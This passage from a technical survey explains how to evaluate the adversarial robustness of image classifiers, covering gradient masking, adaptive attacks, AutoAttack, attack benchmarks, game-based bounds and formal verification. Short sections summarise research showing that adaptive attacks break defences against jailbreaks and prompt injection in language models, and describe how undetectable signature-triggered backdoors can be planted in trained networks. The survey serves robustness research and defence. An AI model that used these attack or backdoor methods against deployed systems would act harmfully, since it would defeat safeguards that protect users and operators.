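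Multiplying both scores of the example network by 1,000 changes neither its decisions nor its maximum safe radius, but it can stop an attack that uses cross-entropy, the most common training loss. With two classes and a margin m, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is the gradient of −m multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m). At (0.2, 0.1) the margin is now 1,100, so the multiplier is about e^(−1100), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack that succeeded in three steps therefore no longer moves. If it uses minus the margin as its loss instead, it succeeds as before.

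*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this effect in a published CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every entry of the network's gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy barely reduced its accuracy. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradients, and the same attack then reduced accuracy much further.

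### How adaptive attacks broke published defences

Masking misled many researchers who had tested their defences in good faith. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a proof. Seven of them depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partially, each under the threat model in the defence's own paper.

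Athalye and colleagues traced the useless gradients to three causes and designed an attack to counter each. Some defences contained a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image first. The attack ran the filter as usual but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences made random choices at test time, so a single gradient reflected only one draw. For these, the attack averaged the gradient over many draws. A third group ran long chains of computation in which the gradient shrank to nothing or blew up. Athalye and colleagues rewrote the problem in terms of other variables so that they could compute the gradient without going through the chain.

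Accuracy under these attacks was 0% for four of the seven defences, 5% and 9% for two more, and 55% for the last, a defence for handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% for the principle behind that defence, but imperfections in the working version hindered the attack. Where a paper had combined its defence with adversarial training, these figures are for the defence alone.

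Both defences without masked gradients relied on adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims. The other kept 15% at half that radius.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack has failed to search properly. The table lists each sign with its reason and check. The last row adds the symptom that Croce and Hein measured.

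| Sign | Why it points to a fault in the attack | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack should be stronger, so it is probably stuck | Run both at the same radius |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Extra knowledge cannot make the best attack weaker | Run an attack that uses no gradients |
| Some inputs survive an unlimited radius | The attacker could replace the whole image | Remove the limit and look for 0% accuracy |
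| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack should find them more easily | Try 100,000 or more random points per input |
| A larger radius brings no more successes | The larger region contains the smaller one and should hold many more failures | Plot accuracy against radius |
| Most gradient entries are exactly zero | The attack has no direction to follow | Count the zeros, then rescale the scores |

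PGD started at (0, 0) on the example network shows several of these signs at once. It finds no misclassified point at any radius, even an unlimited one, and random sampling does better. At ε = 1 the network misclassifies 9/64 of the square, or about 14%, so the chance that a hundred random points all miss the misclassified region is less than one in three million.

Random sampling is a powerful test for a network with only two inputs, but it is a weak one with thousands of inputs, as Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with random noise showed. Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs of masking may not cover every case.

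### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that its results would not depend on an evaluator's skill in tuning it. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

The first attack, APGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The step starts at twice the radius. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations, the attack halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Each move also adds a quarter of the previous one. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD matched or beat the best of six other versions of PGD on most of the 43 networks Croce and Hein tested.

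The second attack changes the loss to one that is immune to rescaling. If z1 ≥ z2 ≥ z3 are the three highest scores and zy is the score of the correct class, the loss is

−(zy − highest wrong score) / (z1 − z3).

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to the two-class example. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

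The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the largest loss within a fixed radius. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so flat regions like the left triangle do not stop it in the same way. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The next table shows why the mix matters. It covers four CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ radius of about 8/255, each labelled by the first author of the paper that proposed it. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and "reported" is the figure from the original paper.

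| Network | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 31.40 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 52.40 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

An evaluator who tried only the first attack on Pang's network would have reported a robust accuracy of 89.48%, but the true figure is zero. On Xiao's network, FAB found no adversarial examples and the attack that doesn't use gradients did best, which is the second sign in the earlier list. The four attacks on Xiao's network also succeeded on somewhat different images, so together they lowered its accuracy more than any one did alone.

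AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 deterministic networks, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. In the exception, its result was within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine configurations of randomised defences, using versions of the attacks that average over random draws. All nine scored lower than reported, seven by more than ten points and two by over thirty.

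One of the digit classifiers tested with AutoAttack has a verified lower bound on its robust accuracy, which limits how far the attack's estimate can be from the true value. The classifier's original paper reported 96.38% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.3. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and the verified bound is 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore overstates robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points for this network, whereas the original attack overstated it by at least 2.42. For most of the other networks, no proven bound comes near the attacked accuracy, so the remaining error could be large.

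### Why a standard test is not enough

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the ultimate attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) go further in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They broke 13 defences from leading conferences, whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Some of the methods worked on several defences, but no single method would have broken all 13.

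The two positions are compatible because they concern different outcomes. If AutoAttack finds adversarial examples, they are genuine whatever the defence, and the evaluator did not need to tune the attack. If AutoAttack fails, the evaluator still has to ask which feature of the defence might have caused its four component attacks to fail. That feature can be very specific. The randomised ensembles in the previous section appeared robust until Dbouk and Shanbhag stopped attacking the average loss.

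Croce and Hein report that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines for careful evaluation sometimes made mistakes, and they blame the lack of a reliable automatic protocol. Tramèr and colleagues' results suggest another cause. People who attack a defence they designed may overlook the same weakness they missed when designing it. An automatic test cannot solve that problem, but having someone independent attack the defence might.

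### Measuring the attacks themselves

An attack can also fail because of its code. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. They tested these implementations on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward combined, and the benchmark kept the best adversarial example found instead of the last.

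Their score compares each attack with the best result that any attack in the pool achieved. For every image they take the smallest distance at which some attack succeeded. These distances give a curve of accuracy against radius, which reaches zero at some radius ε0. If c is the clean accuracy, A the area under one attack's curve up to ε0, and A* the area under the best curve, the score is

(c × ε0 − A) / (c × ε0 − A*).

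Suppose a test set has two images, both classified correctly, and the smallest known distances are 1 and 3. Then ε0 is 3 and A* is 2. An attack that finds distances of 2 and 3 has an area of 2.5, so its score is 0.5/1, or 50%.

The same attack could score very differently depending on who had programmed it. For L1, a norm that adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The ART version made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up its fixed number of passes before it could try smaller radii. Restarts made the attack on the two-input network succeed, but here they lowered the score.

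On ImageNet, the inventors' own APGD code scored only 39.1% in L∞, while a reimplementation that used a different loss by default scored 97%. Using the original code therefore does not guarantee a strong attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short account of the benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it.

No attack scored 100% in any norm, which supports combining several. But the score compares each attack only with the best distances found by the same pool of attacks. If they all miss a closer adversarial example, the leading attack still scores close to 100%. In the two-image example, an undiscovered failure at a distance of 0.1 would not change any of the scores.

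Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used this score to assemble stronger combinations of attacks. They used 17 networks to choose the attacks and the number of passes for each, then compared the resulting combinations with AutoAttack on 13 other networks, with 1,000 images per network. At the usual L2 radii, their largest combination lowered accuracy under attack by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. For one ImageNet network, accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. In L∞, where AutoAttack was already strong, the new combination was weaker by 0.2 points on average. Their pool contains only attacks that use gradients, and they acknowledge that it cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients.

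Researchers can also study the path of an attack as well as its result. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained three networks of the same small design on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at L∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule then recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

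The average loss rose along similar curves for the two adversarially trained networks and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies under attack at a radius of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness and that the number of steps before the first error is a better one.

The comparison does not support the first conclusion well, because the loss curves come from attacks at a radius of 0.1, where the two networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%. Similar curves are to be expected from such similar scores. The step count is also a poor separate measure, since an image that survives all 20 steps is by definition one on which that run of the attack failed. The gradient directions are more informative. The network trained at 0.2 was at least as robust at both radii as the one trained at 0.1, yet its successive gradients were far less aligned at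 the first step (0.198 against 0.758, where 1 means the same direction). A smooth path for the attack therefore does not indicate a robust network, at least for this design.

### Leaderboards and the choice of radius

RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed radius per norm. Scionis and colleagues took most of their 30 networks from it. On their sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at an L∞ radius of 8/255, the two most accurate networks both had 67.8% accuracy and a third had 66.5%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the top two had 53.9% and 53.8%. The study did not include every entry on the leaderboard, so these networks lead only among those tested. Each figure is based on 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

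The ranking also depends on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in L∞. They propose ranking networks by the area under the whole curve instead, which moves the CIFAR-10 network ranked third in L∞ to first. This avoids choosing one arbitrary radius, but it also counts radii that an attacker may never use. It is therefore better suited to comparing networks in general than to making a decision about a particular system.

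They also suggest a way to save computation. If an attack that uses little computation already puts a new network's curve below the curve that a more computationally intensive attack gave for an established one, the evaluator can reject the new network at once. They point out that more searching can only lower the new network's curve. But the established network's curve is also just an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further. The rejection is a sensible working rule, but proving that the new network is less robust would require a certified lower bound for the established one.

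### AI agents as attackers, and language models as targets

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can automate adaptive attacks by breaking published defences against adversarial examples without human help. The benchmark contains code from real research projects and simplified exercises written for teaching. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. Another model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

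The gap suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with untidy research code. These results come from models available by early 2025 and don't show what the much more capable systems of late 2026 can do. If agents become good at this work, evaluators will be able to use them to build an adaptive attack against every new defence, though an agent's failure to break a defence will prove no more than a person's.

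Defences for language models have failed in much the same way as earlier defences for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model processes). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

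The original evaluations had mostly used fixed sets of known attacks, which corresponds to an attacker who chooses attacks before seeing the defence. Text adds a further difficulty because these attackers may write whatever they like, so there is no radius ε within which to define robust accuracy or try to prove it. Attacks can still give an upper bound, but how tight it is depends entirely on the effort put into them.

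### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test can always expose a network's weaknesses if the person who trained it is malicious. That person can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key alter almost any input slightly and get a chosen output.

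Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. The altered network behaves like the original unless its input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two networks differ. If secure signatures exist, no algorithm can do that in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which is a basic assumption of modern cryptography.

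A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check, so the first result does not cover this case. The second construction does, but only for particular types of network. One type uses random Fourier features, a method that fixes a random first layer and trains only what follows it. The malicious trainer runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient test, even one given the weights and the training data, can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, provided that a problem related to hard lattice problems is also hard to solve. A similar result for simple networks with random ReLU units depends on a different hardness assumption.

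A network may therefore have an adversarial example near every input even though no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust network. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored network at a radius that includes the backdoor's changes. If the verifier is also efficient, it can hardly ever certify honest networks of the same type at that radius, because doing so would distinguish them from the backdoored one.

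The theorem does not show that networks trained in good faith contain such backdoors, or that attacks on them must fail. It also does not cover verifiers with unlimited time, or networks whose designers trained them to be easy to verify.

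## Bounding the safe radius with a two-player search

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius but not a lower bound. Wu and colleagues built DeepGame, a tool that computes both bounds for a single input and keeps tightening them as it runs. The tool runs a feature-selection game on a finite grid of inputs. It needs a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, to extend the result to inputs between the grid points.

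### Two players who search

DeepGame first divides the image's input values into features, which are non-overlapping groups that together cover the whole image. The game starts at the original image, and each round has three steps.

1. Player I picks a feature.
2. Player II picks one value in that feature and raises or lowers it by a fixed step τ.
3. DeepGame runs the network on the result. The game ends if the network makes an error or if the total change exceeds a radius d set in advance.

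The outcome is the distance between the final input and the original. Player II always tries to minimize it. In the cooperative version Player I does too, so the two act as a single searcher who can reach any point on the grid, and the value of the game is the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid.

Suppose each input of the two-input network is a separate feature and τ is 0.25. Player I picks x1 three times, and Player II raises it by τ each time. The margin falls from 1.5 to 1, then 0.5, then 0, and the game ends at a distance of 0.75, which is the maximum safe radius.

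In the competitive version, Player I wants the outcome to be large. Wu and colleagues call the value of this game feature robustness. They illustrate it with a picture of a cat, measuring distance by the number of changed pixels. Changing two pixels is enough to cause an error if they can be anywhere in the picture, so the overall radius is 2. More changes are needed if they must all fall within one feature.

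| Feature | Fewest changed pixels that cause an error |
|---|---|
| Sky | 3 |
| Trees | 4 |
| Cat | 3 |
| Grass | 5 |

In a simple version of the game, Player I picks one feature and keeps it. Player I's best choice is the grass, which gives a value of 5. With a budget of four pixels, Player II cannot cause an error by changing only the grass, but could by changing two pixels elsewhere. With a budget of seven, every feature is fragile. In the full game, Player I may switch features between rounds and so can do at least as well.

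Player I is a way to organise the search, not a defender, so the game has no bearing on the equilibria of the attack-defence game. Nobody can force a real attacker to change only the grass. Feature robustness is never smaller than the maximum safe radius and can be much larger, so treating it as the distance within which an image is safe would overstate the image's robustness.

In the example network, if Player I picks x2 every time, Player II needs six steps of 0.25 to reach an error at a distance of 1.5, which is twice the maximum safe radius.

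Feature robustness also depends on how the evaluator groups inputs into features. If x1 and x2 belong to one feature, Player I has no choice and the value drops to 0.75. Splitting features more finely can only raise the value, because it leaves Player II fewer options in each round. Wu and colleagues offer several ways to define features. One ranks pixels by their influence on the network's output, another uses SIFT, a standard method for finding distinctive points in an image, and a third groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Feature robustness values are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same features. In the cooperative game, the choice of features affects the speed of the search but not the value of the game.

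### From the grid to every input

The grid contains every input whose values each differ from the original's by a whole number of steps. Adversarial examples may also lie between grid points, so the search needs an argument that covers those inputs too.

Suppose that the score for class c changes by at most ħc per unit of distance. The lead of the correct class y over class c then changes by at most ħy + ħc per unit. Let K be the largest of these sums, so that the margin falls by at most K per unit of distance. Let h be the greatest distance from any input to its nearest grid point, which is half a grid cell measured corner to corner. For n inputs,

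h = τ/2 in L∞, √n × τ/2 in L2, and n × τ/2 in L1.

The guarantee follows in four steps.

1. If a correctly classified grid point has a margin of at least K × h, the margin cannot fall below zero anywhere within h of it.
2. Suppose that every correctly classified grid point in the region meets this condition. An adversarial example between grid points must then have a misclassified grid point within h.
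3. The nearest misclassified grid point, at distance R, is therefore at most h farther away than the nearest adversarial example of any kind.
4. The misclassified grid point is itself an adversarial example, so the maximum safe radius cannot exceed R.

Together these give

R − h ≤ r(x) ≤ R.

Wu and colleagues state the condition for every grid point in the region, although the proof needs it only at correctly classified points. At misclassified points, they use the lead of whichever class wins. They also count a tie as correct, which matters only on the decision boundary.

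### The condition near a decision boundary

The margin approaches zero near a decision boundary, so a correctly classified grid point there may fail the condition. A smaller step lowers the required margin K × h, but it also places new grid points closer to the boundary, where the margins are smaller.

Suppose the region contains a misclassified grid point. A path within the region connects the original input to that point, changing one value by one step at a time. Somewhere on the path, a correctly classified point is next to a misclassified one. The margin drops to zero or below between these two points, which are τ apart, so at the correctly classified point it is at most K × τ. The condition requires the margin there to be at least K × h, so h can be no larger than τ.

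This is possible in L∞, because h is τ/2. In L2 it requires √n ≤ 2, so the network can have at most four inputs, and in L1 it can have at most two. An MNIST image has 784 values, so h is 14τ in L2, and the condition requires a margin at least 14 times the largest margin the last correct point can have. The step size cancels out of this comparison, so a smaller one does not help.

For images measured in L1 or L2, the condition can therefore hold only when the network classifies every grid point in the region correctly. The theorem then proves that the whole region is robust, provided the check also includes any grid points just outside the region that are nearest to some input inside it. This result is useful, but it does not locate the nearest adversarial example to within half a cell.

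In L∞, the condition can hold even when the region contains adversarial examples, depending on how the grid lines up with the boundary. For the example network, K is 2, so the required margin is 2 × τ/2 = τ. The next table gives the outcome for three step sizes, with the region extending to the nearest misclassified grid point.

| Step τ | Smallest positive margin on the grid | Margin required | R | Range given by the formula |
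|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.875 to 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 to 0.75 |

The true radius is 0.75. The first and third ranges contain it, but the second does not. An evaluator who chose a step of 0.35 and skipped the check would claim robustness up to 0.875, although the network fails at 0.75. The coarser step of 0.5 gives a correct range.

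The 0.35 grid can be used safely. The condition holds at every grid point within 0.35 of the original, and the cells around those points cover all inputs within 0.525, so the radius lies between 0.525 and 1.05. This lower bound approaches the true radius as the step shrinks, because the margin has a positive minimum within any smaller radius. But nobody can say in advance how small the step must be to reach a given accuracy.

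The guarantee also depends on K, a Lipschitz constant that Wu and colleagues assume is known but do not require to be tight. If K is larger than necessary, the proof still holds but gives a smaller safe radius. In the example network, each ReLU unit can change by up to twice the L∞ change in the inputs, and adding the two units can double that again, so multiplying the limits for the two layers gives K = 4. Dividing the original margin of 1.5 by 4 proves a safe radius of only 0.375, while the correct value of K = 2 gives 0.75. Using a value that is too small can make the proof invalid, as with K = 1, which would give a radius of 1.5.

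An estimate of K from sampled gradients is therefore not enough. Huang and colleagues report this objection to CLEVER, which estimates K from samples and so gives only a statistical approximation of a lower bound. Wu and colleagues describe DeepGame as mainly a black-box method, but the methods they cite for bounding K, such as FastLin and CROWN, need the network's weights. Once K is known, the search itself doesn't need the weights.

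### Narrowing the bounds

DeepGame gets its upper bounds from Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play board games. The tree's root is the original image and its branches are the players' moves. Each iteration works down the tree to a leaf, adds the moves available there, plays random moves from each new position until the game ends, and passes the resulting distances back up. On the way down it picks branches at random, with weights proportional to

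d × v/t + √(2 ln V / v).

Here v is the number of visits to the branch, t is the sum of the distances found through it, and V is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours branches that have led to close adversarial examples, and the second favours branches with few visits.

Any adversarial example this search finds is genuine regardless of K, so its distance is a valid upper bound on the safe radius. The search also uses no gradients, so it can leave the point (0, 0) on the example network, where PGD did not move.

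DeepGame computes lower bounds in the cooperative game with A*, a search algorithm that always expands the most promising position next. It ranks each position by its distance from the original plus an estimate of the remaining distance to an error. The estimate is the margin divided by K, which never exceeds the true remaining distance. Such an estimate is called admissible, and it normally ensures that A* reaches the nearest goal first.

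That assurance requires the two distances to sum to the total distance from the original input. They do in L1 if no step undoes an earlier one, but they may not in L2. On the example network, the position (0, 0.25) has a margin of 1.25, so the estimate is 0.625 and the total is 0.875. But raising x1 from there leads to an error at (0.75, 0.25), which is only 0.79 from the original in L2. The total therefore overstates the distance, and the usual proof no longer applies.

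Once A* has explored all positions up to a given number of moves without finding an error, it can also take the distance at that depth as a new lower bound. Wu and colleagues treat all positions at the same depth as equally far from the original. But in L2, two steps on one pixel give a distance of 2τ, while single steps on two pixels give about 1.41τ, so a sound bound must use the smaller distance. The bound also holds only for the grid, and extending it to all inputs lowers it by a further h.

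The competitive game uses alpha-beta pruning instead of A* to compute the best result for Player I while skipping moves that cannot affect it. In the cat picture, suppose the search has already established that an attack on the trees requires changing four pixels. Once it finds a three-pixel attack on the sky, it can stop examining the sky, because Player I would choose the trees anyway. Limiting the search depth gives a lower bound, which rises as the search goes deeper.

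### How far apart the bounds stayed

Wu and colleagues ran both searches on an MNIST image of a 4. After a few iterations, the upper bound on its L2 radius was 2.84, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. The upper bound is equivalent to turning about eight pixels from black to white, and the lower bound to changing one pixel by about three of its 255 grey levels.

If the lower figure, 0.012, is a bound for the grid, subtracting h = 14τ leaves a positive bound only when τ is below about 0.00086, roughly a fifth of a grey level. Wu and colleagues give neither the step size nor the Lipschitz constant for this run, so a reader cannot check which inputs the 0.012 bound covers.

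The bounds for feature robustness were closer together. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship divided into ten features, the upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75 in three iterations. The most robust feature changed each time, from the fourth to the eighth to the ninth. Wu and colleagues give 0.48 as the distance at which at least one feature is still robust, though in the same passage they report that the lower bound rose from 0.42 to 0.56. In three of the ten features, changing a single value was enough to cause an error, so a bound of 0.48 on feature robustness does not guarantee that the whole image is robust.

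They also report a traffic sign for which Player I won, meaning that at least one feature appeared robust within the allowed radius. They used Monte Carlo tree search, so unless the search exhausted the tree, this result is only a failed attack and does not prove that the feature is robust.

The gap is wide because the upper bound is easier to improve than the lower bound. A random game can find by chance an error that involves many pixels, and a single error lowers the upper bound. To raise the lower bound, the search must rule out every combination of changes at the next depth, and each new depth raises it by at most one small step. With 784 pixels that can each move up or down, there are up to 1,568 inputs one step from the original, about 1.2 million at two steps and over 640 million at three.

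Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve the game grows polynomially with d/τ but exponentially with the number of inputs. They estimate the size of the game tree at roughly 1000^20 for small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50000^100 for ImageNet. In an experiment on the same image of a 4, they kept the number of iterations fixed and raised the number of features the players could change from two to all ten. The bounds moved further apart as the number of features grew.

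A larger Lipschitz constant increases the number of grid points. Doubling the constant halves the permitted step, which doubles the number of grid values for each input and multiplies the number of grid points by about 2^n. The preprint incorrectly describes this number as inversely proportional to the constant. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020), a doctoral thesis that covers the same method, describes it as proportional. The thesis is right that the number increases with the constant, but the growth is much faster than proportional.

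### DeepGame as an attack

The cooperative game also produces adversarial examples, and Wu and colleagues compared DeepGame with five other tools at finding them. They used the first 1,000 test images of each data set, kept those that the network classified correctly, and allowed ten minutes per image. The table gives the average time and the average number of pixels changed, where fewer pixels mean a stronger attack.

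| Tool | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame needed to change the fewest pixels on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE changed slightly fewer than DeepGame and was about 20 times as fast. DeepGame also improved greatly on SafeCV, an earlier version of the game method. The Carlini–Wagner attack was limited to 100 iterations, and a longer run might have brought it closer to DeepGame or past it.

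None of these results comes with a guarantee. L0 ignores how much a pixel changes, so no Lipschitz constant can bound the effect of a change from its L0 size. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues also deliberately inflated the estimate in A*, which helps the search find errors sooner but makes it useless for lower bounds.

DeepGame also found adversarial examples for a traffic-light classifier that labels each image as red, green or no traffic light. The network had won a public challenge run by Nexar, a company that collects dashboard-camera footage, with an accuracy above 90%. Each input has 37,632 values (112 × 112 pixels in three colours), and DeepGame changed the network's label by altering an average of 4.85 of them. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light as green with 90% confidence.

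In a second test, the goal was to change images so that the network labelled them "green". Excluding those it already labelled green left 500 of the original 1,000 images. The search succeeded on all 500, with an average L0 distance of 3.23. Both averages are upper bounds on the L0 safe radius, since some images may need fewer changes.

These adversarial examples prove a lack of robustness to an attacker who can set individual pixels in the camera's digital image to any value. They do not show how often dirt or a sticker in the street would have the same effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are somewhat artificial, because a real car would also use other sensors.

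### Later work

Wu and colleagues published the journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020. Wu's thesis from the same year extends the game to video. Player I picks an optical flow, which describes how parts of the picture move from one frame to the next, and Player II changes values within it. A gradient-based search replaces Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound, while A* still provides the lower bound.

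The thesis handles L0 with a separate tool, DeepTRE, which does not use the game. Wu used it to compare seven MNIST networks by their average L0 safe radius over 1,000 test images. Accuracy predicted the ranking poorly. The deepest network had the highest accuracy, 99.41%, but was less robust than a much simpler one with 97.95%.

Huang and colleagues' survey lists DeepGame among the methods with converging bounds and considers these methods suitable for large networks, though it notes that they may have other limitations. Three of DeepGame's developers co-wrote the survey, so its assessment is not independent. DeepGame's bounds can also remain far apart even on a small image, as with the bounds of 0.012 and 2.84.

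These publications date from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show whether evaluators still use DeepGame. Huang and colleagues explain that the difficulty of searching over inputs depends on the number of inputs, while methods that turn the network into a set of constraints become harder to run as the number of hidden units grows. This suggests that a grid search like DeepGame's makes most sense for a large network with few inputs, such as a controller that reads a handful of sensors. For images, verifiers that use the network's weights don't have to cover the input space point by point.

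## Proving robustness over a whole region: bounds and case splitting

A verifier that uses the network's weights can compute with whole ranges of values instead of single inputs. For an input x and a radius ε, its task is to find the smallest margin in the region:

M(ε) = the minimum of m(x′) over all valid x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The network is robust at x exactly when M(ε) is positive. With more than two classes, the verifier can compare the correct class with each wrong class and take the smallest result, so a digit classifier needs nine comparisons per image. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states the problem in this form for networks with ReLU units. For the two-input network, M(ε) is 1.5 − 2ε. For a large network the exact minimum is hard to find, so many verifiers instead compute a number L guaranteed to be no greater than M(ε).

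### The possible answers

If L is positive, the network is robust at x. If L is zero or negative, the true minimum may still be positive, so the verifier needs a counterexample to show that the network is not robust.

| Answer | What the verifier found | What follows if the verifier is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | A positive lower bound on the margin | No adversarial example exists within ε |
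| Counterexample | An allowed input with a margin of zero or less | The network is not robust at x |
| Unknown | A lower bound of zero or less, and no counterexample | Nothing |
| Timeout | No answer within the time limit | Nothing |

Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the property holds. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs, but it can still be sound and is usually much faster.

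Many tools print "unsat" for robust and "sat" for a counterexample, because the standard file format describes a counterexample and the tool reports whether one exists. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring rule that gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect answer. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. Even a tool that uses a sound method can give a wrong answer because of bugs or rounding errors.

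### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Each ReLU unit is either active, with an output equal to its sum, or inactive, with an output of zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the margin is a linear function of the inputs. Linear programming, the standard method for minimising a linear function under linear constraints, can then find the margin's exact minimum over an L∞ region. Checking every combination of states is difficult because there are so many of them.

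Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced an algorithm that avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive units. It treats each unit's sum and output as separate variables, whose values may temporarily be inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, using an extended version of the simplex algorithm for linear programming, and splits a unit into active and inactive cases only when repairs keep failing. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20. They proved, among other properties, that the system always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

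Mixed-integer programming leaves the choice of states to a general-purpose solver. Suppose a unit's sum u lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive. Its output h then satisfies four constraints, in which t must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, h ≤ b × t, h ≤ u − a × (1 − t).

The constraints force h = u when t = 1 and h = 0 when t = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier, which produced the exact accuracies in the opening section, uses mixed-integer programming.

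If t may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. The last two constraints then combine into

h ≤ b × (u − a) / (b − a).

This is no longer exact, but it is the basis of most fast verifiers.

### Three bounds for the example network

In the region where x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε, the values of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2ε and 2ε.

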